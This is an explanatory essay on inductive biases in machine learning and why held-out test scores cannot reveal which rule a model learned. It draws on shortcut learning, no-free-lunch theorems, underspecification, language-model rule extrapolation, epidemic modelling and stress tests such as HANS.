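# Inductive biases of trained models and why a held-out test does not reveal them

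## What an inductive bias is and what a held-out test measures

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples rather than from hand-written rules. To get a program that tells cows from camels, a developer collects labeled pictures and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's outputs match the labels. Many rules match the same labels. The procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of those rules rather than another.

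Rules that agree on the training pictures can disagree on other pictures, so it matters which rule a model has learned. Developers usually test a model by keeping some examples out of training, chosen at random from the same collection, and counting the model's mistakes on them. This held-out test does not reveal which rule the model learned, because two models can follow different rules, make equally few mistakes on the test, and then fail in quite different situations once people use them.

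Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, as in an example from *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). A model could classify all of these pictures correctly using either the animal's shape or the background's colour. The held-out pictures come from the same collection and have the same pairing, so either rule would classify them all correctly too. The example is simplified, but the problem occurs in practice. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

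### Why a learner needs a bias

If we describe each picture only by the animal's shape and the background, there are four kinds of picture, and the training set contains two of them. A rule has to give an answer for all four. The training data fix two of those answers and leave the other two open, so exactly four rules fit the data.

| Rule | Cow on grass (in training) | Camel on sand (in training) | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
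|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Go by background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only if shape and background both fit | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| "Cow" if either one fits | cow | camel | cow | cow |

For a cow on sand, two of the rules give "cow" and two give "camel". The same tie occurs for a camel on grass. Labeling more kinds of picture doesn't break the tie for the kinds still unlabeled. With a third fact, such as day or night, there are eight kinds of picture. Even after seven are labeled, two rules still fit, and they differ only on the eighth. A learner that treats all consistent rules alike can therefore only repeat the labels in its training set.

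The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made essentially this argument in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and DesJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). The no-free-lunch theorems later expressed the point mathematically, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that it also applies to deep neural networks.

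An inductive bias can exclude some rules entirely, as when a learner that receives only black-and-white pictures cannot form a rule about green. It can also leave every rule available but favour some over others. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call these restriction and preference in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, and they describe a 2017 experiment which suggests that restriction plays only a small part in large networks. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. A network that can memorise random labels excludes very few rules. If it still does well on real pictures, something must favour some of the rules it could have learned over others.

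### Where the preference comes from

The optimiser is one place to look, and a small calculation shows how it can break a tie without anybody intending it to. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels into a formal dataset in which the background signal is a hundred times as large as the animal signal. Cut each signal down to one number and leave out the noise. A cow on grass is then a shape signal of 0.01 and a background signal of 1, with the label +1. A camel on sand is −0.01 and −1, with the label −1. If the model is a weighted sum of the two signals, both examples impose the same condition on its weights:

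$$0.01\,w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{background}} = 1.$$

Weights of 100 and 0, which use only shape, satisfy it. So do weights of 0 and 1, which use only background, and all other pairs on the line through these two. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. In this model, each step adds some multiple of an example's signals to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the ratio 0.01 to 1, and training stops at about 0.01 and 1. Given a cow on sand, the trained model outputs very nearly −1, which means camel.

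Sterkenburg and colleagues report a general result for linear regression with at least as many features as examples, which is that gradient descent picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights. People often call this a preference for simplicity, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity to good predictions on new data. The cow example supports their objection, since the solution with small weights is the background rule only because the background is the stronger signal.

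Deep networks are not linear, and it is harder to write down how they choose between rules that fit the training data equally well, though some of the factors are known. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the label. The network had a separate weight for every pixel, and it learned position. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture, though such filters could still pick up grass. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, also matters. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it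 has found one simple predictor, so if green already gives the right answers, further training does little to teach the network what a cow looks like. They also cite evidence that large optimiser steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small steps favour complicated patterns and memorisation.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures. Beery and colleagues cropped and flipped their pictures and distorted the colours. Distorting colours should make "green" a less dependable cue while leaving outlines unchanged, so a developer who does it builds in an assumption about what a label should depend on. The random starting weights and the order of the training examples can also affect which cue the model relies on.

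Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested how much these choices change what a model does. In *Trivial or Impossible*, they compared 13 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, starting weights or data order. Accuracy ran from about 66% to 71%. All 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the validation pictures right and the same 14.3% wrong, and switching the architecture altered the pattern of errors about as little as allowing random variation in the hardware. When they removed the pictures that nearly every network got right or nearly every network got wrong, the overlap between the errors of different networks fell, in many cases almost to chance. Removing cases of agreement accounts for some of that fall, but as Meding and colleagues point out, any two networks could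 still have agreed on the remaining pictures. The differences between the networks were concentrated in a minority of the pictures, so they barely affected overall accuracy.

### Two things people call inductive bias, and two more they call bias

Researchers use "inductive bias" to describe both a learning procedure, as in "networks trained this way tend to pick up on colour", and one finished model, as in "this classifier relies on the grass". It helps to reserve *inductive bias of a learner* for the procedure's preference and to use *bias encoded by a trained model* for the rule that the model's predictions follow where the training data left the choice open.

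Evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. A classifier that goes by grass may come from a procedure with a strong lean towards colour. It may also come from a procedure with hardly any lean, whose random starting weights happened to lead there, and looking at one model won't separate these cases. In the other direction, a procedure that leans towards colour will still produce a model that goes by shape if the developer adds enough cows on beaches. (Geirhos and colleagues count the training data as a part of the inductive bias. The narrower usage keeps apart what the data settled and what they left open.)

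Pretraining makes a trained model's biases part of the next learner's inductive bias, so the two are harder to separate. Beery and colleagues started with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, rather than with random weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on pictures of wild animals. Before fine-tuning, the network was a finished model, and researchers could have tested which cues it used. For the new task, it was the learner's starting point, and the new rule could readily use whatever the network already detected easily, such as grass.

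*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a system cannot escape Mitchell's argument by getting its bias entirely from experience, because learning a bias from past tasks is itself a learning problem. The system must still choose among biases that fit those tasks equally well. Pretraining moves the starting assumptions to an earlier stage, where they are harder to see.

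Both senses differ from social bias, which is what newspapers mean by a biased algorithm. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. In *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), Hellström, Dignum and Bensch put inductive bias and social bias in separate categories of their taxonomy. They conclude that inductive bias may or may not contribute to social bias, and can help as well as harm. Geirhos and colleagues cite a case that shows the connection, a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions to prefer men. The records were prejudiced, but gender was also an easy predictor for the model to find. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from things like the name of a women's college.

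Statisticians use "bias" in another sense, as in "bias and variance". If we train a learner on many different samples and average its predictions for one input, bias is the distance between that average and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions scatter from sample to sample. *How to Shift Bias* relates this to the machine-learning sense. A learner with the strongest possible inductive bias has the least variance, since the sample can't change its answer. Its statistical bias is minimal if the built-in answer is right and maximal if it is wrong. For example, a learner that always classifies by background has no variance but misclassifies every cow on sand.

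### What the held-out score measures

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on "one simple trick", splitting the data. Developers usually split it into three parts. They adjust the model's weights on the training set, use the validation set to compare candidate models or decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for the end, because the chosen model's score on data used to choose it tends to be too high. Beery and colleagues, for example, used pictures from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. They trained on 13,553 images from ten locations, validated on 3,484 from the same locations, and tested on 15,827 that the same cameras took on other days.

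The logic depends on an assumption with the abbreviation iid, for independent and identically distributed: every example, in training and in testing, is a separate random draw from one fixed distribution. Splitting a single collection at random is how developers try to secure it. The quantity they want is the risk of a model $f$, its expected loss on a fresh draw of an input $X$ and a label $Y$,

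$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so that the risk is just the error rate. Nobody can compute this, since nobody has the whole distribution. The held-out score is the average loss on the $n$ test examples, and it stands in for the risk.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a test score can be used to estimate a model's expected performance on a distribution if the test data are independent of the model, are iid draws from that distribution, and are numerous enough. For error rates, it is easy to work out how many are enough. With 10,000 test pictures and a true error rate of 5%, the score has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. This is a strong guarantee that requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it covers only average performance on future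 data of the same kind.

Beery and colleagues also tested the classifier on nine camera locations left out of training. It was wrong on 19% of the animal pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones, although the new locations were in the same region and had the same species in a similar overall mix. The 19% was a valid estimate for the ten familiar locations. The increase does not establish that the classifier had been relying on the background, because when the pictures were cropped to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

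D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that held-out tests are "agnostic to the particular inductive biases encoded by the trained model". For example, the test pictures contain no cow on sand, so what a model would do with one has no effect on its score. In the published version, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores. Their experiments show underspecification in image recognition, medicine and language.

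A held-out test does detect some biases, including memorisation. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did very well on their training data but had a high error rate on the test set. More generally, any bias that reduces accuracy on the training distribution lowers the score. In the formal version of the cow problem, animal and background match in 95%, 97% or 99% of the examples, depending on the batch. At 95%, a model that classifies by background gets one picture in twenty wrong. On a test set of 10,000, that is about 500 mistakes that a model classifying by shape would avoid, which is easy to notice. At 99%, with a test set of 200, it is about two mistakes, which is well within the noise.

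Underspecification does not explain every failure. Suppose the pictures are so blurred that shape gives the right answer 90% of the time and background gives it 95% of the time. A model must then use the background to get the best achievable score, even though this makes it miss the cow on the beach. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a structural mismatch between training and use as a separate problem. When a pipeline is only underspecified, another model with the same score could have recognised the cow, but nothing in the pipeline selects for it. More careful validation on the same sort of pictures would not have helped. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* notes that validation within the training domain cannot, without further assumptions, identify the model that will do well elsewhere.

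## The mathematical argument: equal test scores, different rules

A held-out score is an average over a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far such an average is likely to stray from the average over the whole distribution. Take a finished model $f$ and $n$ independent test examples that played no part in building it. Write $\hat R(f)$ for the share of them that the model gets wrong and $R(f)$ for its risk. Then for any margin $t$,

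$$P\left(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side to 5%, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is 0.0136 for 10,000 examples. So with 95% confidence, the risk lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. This margin is wider than the actual scatter for a model with a 5% error rate, because Hoeffding's bound holds for any error rate.

When a developer picks the best of many models, the margin has to be wider. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version of the bound that can allow for this. Every candidate $h$ gets a weight $P(h)$ before anybody looks at the data, the weights add up to 1, and with probability $1-\delta$

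$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A single candidate has weight 1, which gives a one-sided margin of 1.2 points at 95% confidence. With a thousand equally weighted candidates, the margin rises to 2.2 points. A developer can therefore compare a thousand models on the same 10,000 pictures, keep the best, and still have a useful upper limit on its risk.

### What two equal scores imply

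Suppose two classifiers have error rates $r$ and $s$ on the same distribution. Whenever they give different answers for an input, at least one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than $r + s$. Whenever exactly one of them is wrong, they do disagree, and this has to happen on at least the difference between their error rates. Together:

$$|r - s| \le P\left(f(X) \ne g(X)\right) \le r + s.$$

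Two models that are each wrong on 5% of inputs therefore agree on at least 90% of inputs drawn like the training data. Because their error rates are equal, they can also agree on all of them. With only two labels to choose from, the models disagree on 10% of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same input, and on none if they always do.

The argument uses each model's error rate on the training distribution, so it gives no limit for any other distribution. For any model, we can build a second one that gives the same answer on every input the training distribution can produce and a different answer on every other input. The two have the same risk, but they disagree on every input from a setting that the training distribution leaves out. The shape rule and the background rule for cows and camels are such a pair.

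We can again limit how often the two models disagree if we know how far the new setting departs from the old one. If no kind of input is more than $w$ times as common in the new setting as in training, the models disagree on at most a fraction $w(r+s)$ of inputs there. For two models with 5% error each, this limit reaches 100% when $w = 10$ and so is uninformative.

It doesn't take an impossible input to cause trouble. Suppose that one training picture in 100,000 shows a cow on a beach. A random test set of 10,000 pictures then contains no such cow with probability

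$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

Two models that differ only on beach cows will get identical scores nine times out of ten. In most of the remaining cases, the test set contains a single beach cow and the scores differ by one mistake, or 0.01 percentage points. A test set would need about 300,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of including a beach cow. Even on a huge test set, the difference would look unimportant, because the two risks differ by only 0.001 percentage points. But if the models are used at a seaside farm where every picture shows a cow on a beach, one of them will be wrong every time.

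### No free lunch, and the objection to it

So far we have compared two given models. The no-free-lunch theorems compare learning procedures, and people often cite them to explain why a learner needs an inductive bias. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the idea with a learner who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Whatever procedure the learner follows, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. By this count, always guessing "tasty" does as well as looking for a pattern.

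The same count works for classification. Any of the four rules that fit the cows and camels could be the true one, and across the four every learner averages one mistake on the two kinds of picture left open. In general, if $f^*$ is the true labelling and $A$ is any learner with a training set that does not cover every input,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f^* \sim \text{uniform}}\left[\text{error of } A \text{ outside the training set}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

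Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved more generally that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first does better as targets on which the second does. The theorem counts only errors outside the training set and requires a suitable loss, such as one point per mistake. Its most important assumption is that the average gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the inputs.

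The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to held-out testing. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who have the same set of favourite algorithms. One picks the algorithm with the lowest held-out error, and the other picks the one with the highest. Averaged over all targets, they do equally well on inputs that neither has seen.

Wolpert's theorem does not contradict Hoeffding's bound, which holds for every target. Hoeffding's bound keeps the target fixed and describes how scores vary from one test set to another, while Wolpert's theorem keeps the data fixed and averages over targets. If every labelling were equally likely, good scores would almost never occur. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance of getting at least 95% of 10,000 new two-way labels right would be below $e^{-4050}$. A person who saw such a score and still believed that all labellings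 were equally likely would have to attribute it to luck and expect the model to mislabel about half of the next pictures.

Real classifiers do get such scores, which is one good reason to doubt that real targets are uniformly distributed. Goldblum and colleagues make this objection precise using compression. A random labelling almost never has a description much shorter than the full list of labels. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets and several tabular datasets, and could reject the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, and Goldblum and colleagues take this as evidence that networks and real data share a general bias towards simplicity.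 On the theoretical side, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the uniform average with one that favours simple targets, and some learners then do better than others.

Wolpert answers that showing targets are not uniformly distributed does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. The distribution of targets has to suit that algorithm, and as many distributions suit its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument still assumes uniformity, only now over distributions of targets instead of over targets, and that Wolpert has to justify that assumption. They still accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging: any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

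That seems right, so the theorems should not carry much weight in an argument about test scores. The objection defeats the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't show that a model will recognise cows by shape rather than by background. Both rules are simple compared with a random labelling, and a preference for short descriptions might well favour the background, because green is easier to describe than a cow. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between learning problems on which a learner generalises poorly and unusual test inputs on which a model fails. The disagreement between two equally good models on unusual inputs does not depend on any assumption about how targets are distributed.

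### Prompts that never occur

Language models are a clean example because the freedom to learn different rules remains even with unlimited data. The usual kind, an autoregressive model, takes the beginning of a text and gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. Training adjusts the model so that it gives real texts a high probability, or likelihood. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that likelihood cannot determine everything people care about in such a model.

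Let $p$ be the true distribution of texts and $q$ the model's. Apart from a constant that is the same for all models, the expected test loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much worse $q$ predicts than $p$ itself would. The chain rule of probability splits it into one term for each possible beginning $c$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c:\,p(c)>0} p(c)\;\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\right).$$

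The term for a beginning $c$ is how badly the model predicts the token that follows it, multiplied by how often $c$ occurs, so a beginning that never occurs adds nothing to the loss. A user can still type that beginning as a prompt, and the network will produce probabilities for the next token because it accepts any string. Two models can therefore both have the lowest possible loss and continue that prompt in completely different ways. The completions are non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data from $p$ determines them.

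Reizinger and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny artificial language, $a^n b^n$, whose texts are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules together define it. The first is that a text contains equally many a's and b's, and the second is that an a never follows a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, so no continuation belongs to the language, and the prompt has probability zero. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's, giving abaabb, but doing so does not increase the likelihood.

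Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer (the standard type of language-model network) on every text of the language up to 256 letters long, so more data within that length could not have helped. The test prompts were all 256 strings of eight letters. Only five of them can begin a text of the language, so the other 251 have probability zero. For those 251 prompts, they counted how often the finished string obeyed the first rule. They call the ability to follow the rule on such prompts rule extrapolation.

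They also trained two comparison models with an additional loss on completions of impossible prompts. The completed strings had one more of one letter than of the other in the "adversarial" version, and equal numbers of both in the "oracle" version.

| Training | Validation loss | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
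| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |

The 43.7% is an average over 20 seeds. The oracle's loss is slightly lower than the others, but the losses of the ordinary and adversarial models differ by less than the standard deviation of either. A developer who saw only the losses would have no reason to suspect that one of these two models follows the first rule on almost half of the impossible prompts and the other on none.

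The experiment shows that if ordinary training had produced either comparison model, the loss would not have revealed it. It does not show that ordinary training could have done so, because the comparison models saw extra data. Ordinary training gave the network no incentive to balance the letters after an impossible prompt, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute its 43.7% success rate to inductive biases. However, their baseline is weak, since it is an untrained network that never succeeds, and some of the successes might come from rules cruder than counting, such as adding b's after a run of a's.

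### Prompts that hardly ever occur

Arguably, no text is strictly impossible in real language. If every beginning has a probability above zero, only one model has the lowest possible loss. But no real model reaches that minimum exactly, and a model can come close to it despite errors on rare beginnings. The sum above weights the error on each beginning by its probability, so an error on a beginning with a probability of one in a billion adds only a billionth of its size to the loss.

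Reizinger and colleagues call a property of $p$ *ε-non-identifiable* if some model $q$ with $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon$ lacks it. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American" and a third name, a model with this ability supplies a nationality. Xie and colleagues had already proved that, for a certain family of artificial text distributions, a model that matches the distribution perfectly will learn in context once the prompt contains enough examples.

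The proof that a slightly imperfect model need not do so is short:

1. Start with the perfect model and leave it unchanged except on prompts that consist of $n$ examples and a question.
2. On those prompts, take the two most probable answers and shift just enough probability between them for the second to overtake the first. The model now gives a wrong answer.
3. The change costs at most a constant times the total probability of such prompts.
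4. A prompt with $n$ examples needs a separator after each one, at exactly the right place. If each separator has a probability of at most $c < 1$, all these prompts together have a probability of at most $c^n$, which shrinks exponentially.

If $c$ were one half, prompts with 20 examples would have a total probability below one in a million. A model that got the answer wrong on every one of them would have almost exactly the same loss as a perfect model. As in the beach cow example, the errors are confined to rare inputs, but here those inputs involve an ability that people use every day. Nobody claims that ordinary training produces such a model, and large language models do learn in context, but the proof shows that their low loss is not enough to explain why.

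### Two models that agree on everything

Reizinger and colleagues describe a third kind of freedom, which concerns fine-tuning. Two models with different weights can compute exactly the same function, and further training can then make them compute different functions.

A toy cow classifier shows how. Each signal passes through two weights in a row, so that the output is

$$u_1 v_1 \times \text{shape} + u_2 v_2 \times \text{background}.$$

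Let both products equal 1. In one network, the pair for shape is (10, 0.1) and the pair for background is (1, 1). In a second network, the pairs are swapped. Both networks give the same output for every picture, including every cow on a beach. Now suppose we fine-tune both on a picture in which the two signals are equally strong. A small gradient step changes a product $uv$ in proportion to $u^2 + v^2$, which is 100.01 for the pair (10, 0.1) and 2 for the pair (1, 1). The first network therefore adjusts its use of shape about fifty times as fast as its use of background, and the second does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the two networks will give different outputs for a cow on sand.

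In this case, even a test on unusual inputs would have found no difference between the networks before fine-tuning. As finished models, they had encoded the same bias, but they gave the next learner different inductive biases. Real networks are less clear-cut. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Optimising the larger network favoured other weights with the same pretraining loss, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%.

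### An epidemic with two futures

None of this is peculiar to neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes an example with just two unknown numbers, the standard model of an epidemic. In a population of $N$ people, $S$ are still susceptible and $I$ are infected. An infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average, so that

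$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}.$$

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, $S/N$ is close to 1, and the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose it is 0.1 per day, so that cases double about once a week. The counts fit both an illness that lasts 7 days with $\beta \approx 0.243$ and one that lasts 28 days with $\beta \approx 0.136$. If a forecaster set aside every fifth day of the early data as a test, both versions would pass equally well.

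They part ways when susceptible people start to run out. Infections peak when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, and solving the equations for that moment gives the share of the population that is infected at the peak:

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

The product $\beta D$ is the number of people one patient infects at the start of the epidemic. It is 1.7 for the 7-day illness and 3.8 for the 28-day illness. At the peak, about 10% of the population is infected in the first case and 39% in the second, which could be the difference between crowded hospitals and hospitals that have to turn most patients away.

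D'Amour and colleagues simulated epidemics from these equations and then fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early infections by gradient descent. Because the data came from the model itself, bad forecasts could not be due to a wrong model. The forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fit, which a programmer might choose without much thought. In principle, perfectly exact counts could distinguish the two illnesses early on, because $S$ has already fallen slightly, but any realistic noise would hide the difference. Epidemiologists therefore use other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which help estimate $D$, and surveys of how often people meet, which help estimate $\beta$.

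### Equal networks with different weak points

The epidemic has one free direction. A large network has a great many, and D'Amour and colleagues were able to calculate the consequences for a simplified network called a random feature model:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma(Wx).$$

Training adjusts only the second layer of weights, $\theta$. The first layer, $W$, keeps its random initial values, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. When there are more neurons than training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights. In the analysis, the true relation between inputs and outputs is linear.

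Retraining with a new seed draws a new $W$. When two networks with different draws of $W$ are trained on the same data, their risks on the training distribution become indistinguishable as the networks and the data grow, but the functions they learn differ about as much as two functions with that risk can. D'Amour and colleagues then chose one of the networks and looked for a small fixed shift to add to every test input that would increase its risk the most. The shift roughly tripled that network's risk and hardly changed the other's.

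This result relies on a shift chosen with full knowledge of the target's weights. Natural shifts are rarely this adversarial, so the result does not predict how far performance will fall when, say, a hospital buys a new scanner. It does show that every network trained this way is fragile in some direction, and that the random draw of $W$ determines which one. The average error on ordinary data contains no information about that direction.

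### Measuring bias in bits

If a score does not identify a model's bias, perhaps it can at least measure how much bias there is. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, propose a way of doing this. Choose a broad collection of models, for example all the networks that one gets by training a large network from different random starting weights. Ask how likely a random member of the collection is to have a test error of at most $\varepsilon$. The amount of inductive bias needed to reach that error is

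$$I(\varepsilon) = -\log_2 P\left(\text{test error of a random model} \le \varepsilon\right).$$

If one model in 1,024 does well enough, a developer needs 10 bits of bias on top of the training data, because picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. If half the models do well enough, 1 bit is enough. Boopathy and colleagues calculate the bias that a particular model provides by setting $\varepsilon$ to that model's test error.

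Boopathy and colleagues estimated that recognizing handwritten digits in the MNIST collection requires about 2,570 bits of inductive bias relative to a very broad family of smooth functions, but only 38 bits relative to large neural networks. By this measure, simply choosing a neural network supplies most of the bias. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because good models were too rare to count directly. Instead, they fitted a curve to the errors of 100 sampled networks and estimated the probability of a good model from the curve's far tail. For models from earlier publications, they also had to convert accuracy into squared error by a rough rule. Their estimate for several well-known convolutional networks was 0 bits on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

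Once the collection of models and the test distribution are fixed, the formula's result depends only on the test error. A cow classifier that goes by shape and one that goes by background, each with 1% error, therefore get the same number of bits. Boopathy and colleagues remark that models which generalise similarly must provide similar levels of inductive bias. This is true of the amount of bias, but the calculation leaves out its direction, towards shape or towards grass. The direction would affect the result if somebody computed the test error on cows on beaches instead, but only because the test had changed.

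### Does a good score already prove a good bias?

Mitchell argues that a learner without any bias could not do better than chance on new inputs. A learner that does very well on new inputs must therefore have some bias, but its success does not show that the bias is a good one.

A score of 95% on 10,000 new pictures is not luck, and two models that each have 1% error agree on at least 98% of ordinary inputs. As long as new pictures of cows still show them on grass, a developer loses little by not knowing which rule a model follows.

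A high test score is evidence that the learner has one of the biases that work on data from the training distribution, and it supports each of those biases equally. Concluding from the score that the learner has a "good" bias is a mistake if "good" is then taken to mean suited to the task, rather than suited to the training distribution.

A better defence of held-out tests is that the mathematics only shows what is possible. Equally good models *can* differ without limit on other inputs, but a training procedure may never produce the ones that do. Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive biases to a prior distribution over models, and note that a property the data leave open may be fixed by which solutions the optimiser can reach. If a procedure always arrived at the shape rule, it would not matter that a background rule could get the same score. Only experiments can settle how closely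 test scores track performance on other inputs among the models people actually train. With $a^n b^n$, a model with the same loss could balance the letters on none of the impossible prompts or on all of them, but the 20 ordinary runs did so on between 34% and 63%.

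## Tests on altered inputs and on inputs whose cues conflict

The most direct experiment is to show a trained model the kinds of input that its held-out test lacked. To check whether a cow classifier relies on the animal, a developer can cut cows out of their photographs, paste them onto sand and see what the classifier outputs. A rule based on the cow's shape and a rule based on the background give different answers for these pictures.

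*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* treats such an experiment as the test of a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. A held-out test checks only a contract about average performance. Checking a contract such as "the answer stays the same when only the background changes" requires a stress test, which uses inputs designed to make a model with the wrong bias break the contract. A single changed answer refutes the contract, but even a thousand unchanged answers don't guarantee that the answer will stay the same with the next background.

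### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive tests. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set $D'$ by some feature $A$ of the examples and scores each part separately:

$$D'_a = \{(x_i, y_i) \in D' : A_i = a\}.$$

Fairness researchers split test sets by skin type to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. In the cow example, the attribute $A$ could be the background. The method needs no new data, but it can't measure how the model performs on cows on sand if the test set contains none.

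A shifted test measures average performance on a distribution $P'$ that differs from the training distribution $P$ in a chosen way. The simplest way to build one is to alter every input and keep its label, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(T(x), y)$. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Researchers can also gather new data by a different procedure, as they did for ObjectNet.

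A contrastive test compares a model's outputs for several versions of the same input. Each base input $x_i$ gives a matched set

$$z_i = (T_1(x_i), \ldots, T_k(x_i)),$$

for example one cow pasted onto grass, sand and snow. If the background should make no difference, every set with differing answers is a violation. A shifted test can miss these violations because it only compares averages. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of cows on grass and 90% of the same cows on sand. The average hasn't moved, but if the mistakes fall on different cows, the background has changed the answer for 20% of them.

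### Sentences that share all their words

The best-known stress test for language models uses natural language inference, a task in which the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The word-matching shortcut fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply the hypothesis.

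In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) first checked whether the usual training data would discourage the shortcut. MNLI is a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. Among its pairs with complete word overlap, the hypothesis followed from the premise in 2,158 and did not in 261, so the shortcut is right for 89% of these pairs. If a model got all 261 exceptions wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.07 percentage points, so a held-out test from the same source could hardly detect the problem.

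They then built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples each. It covers word overlap and two narrower shortcuts. The first is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken run of words within it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The second is to assume that a premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its examples and the wrong answer on the other half.

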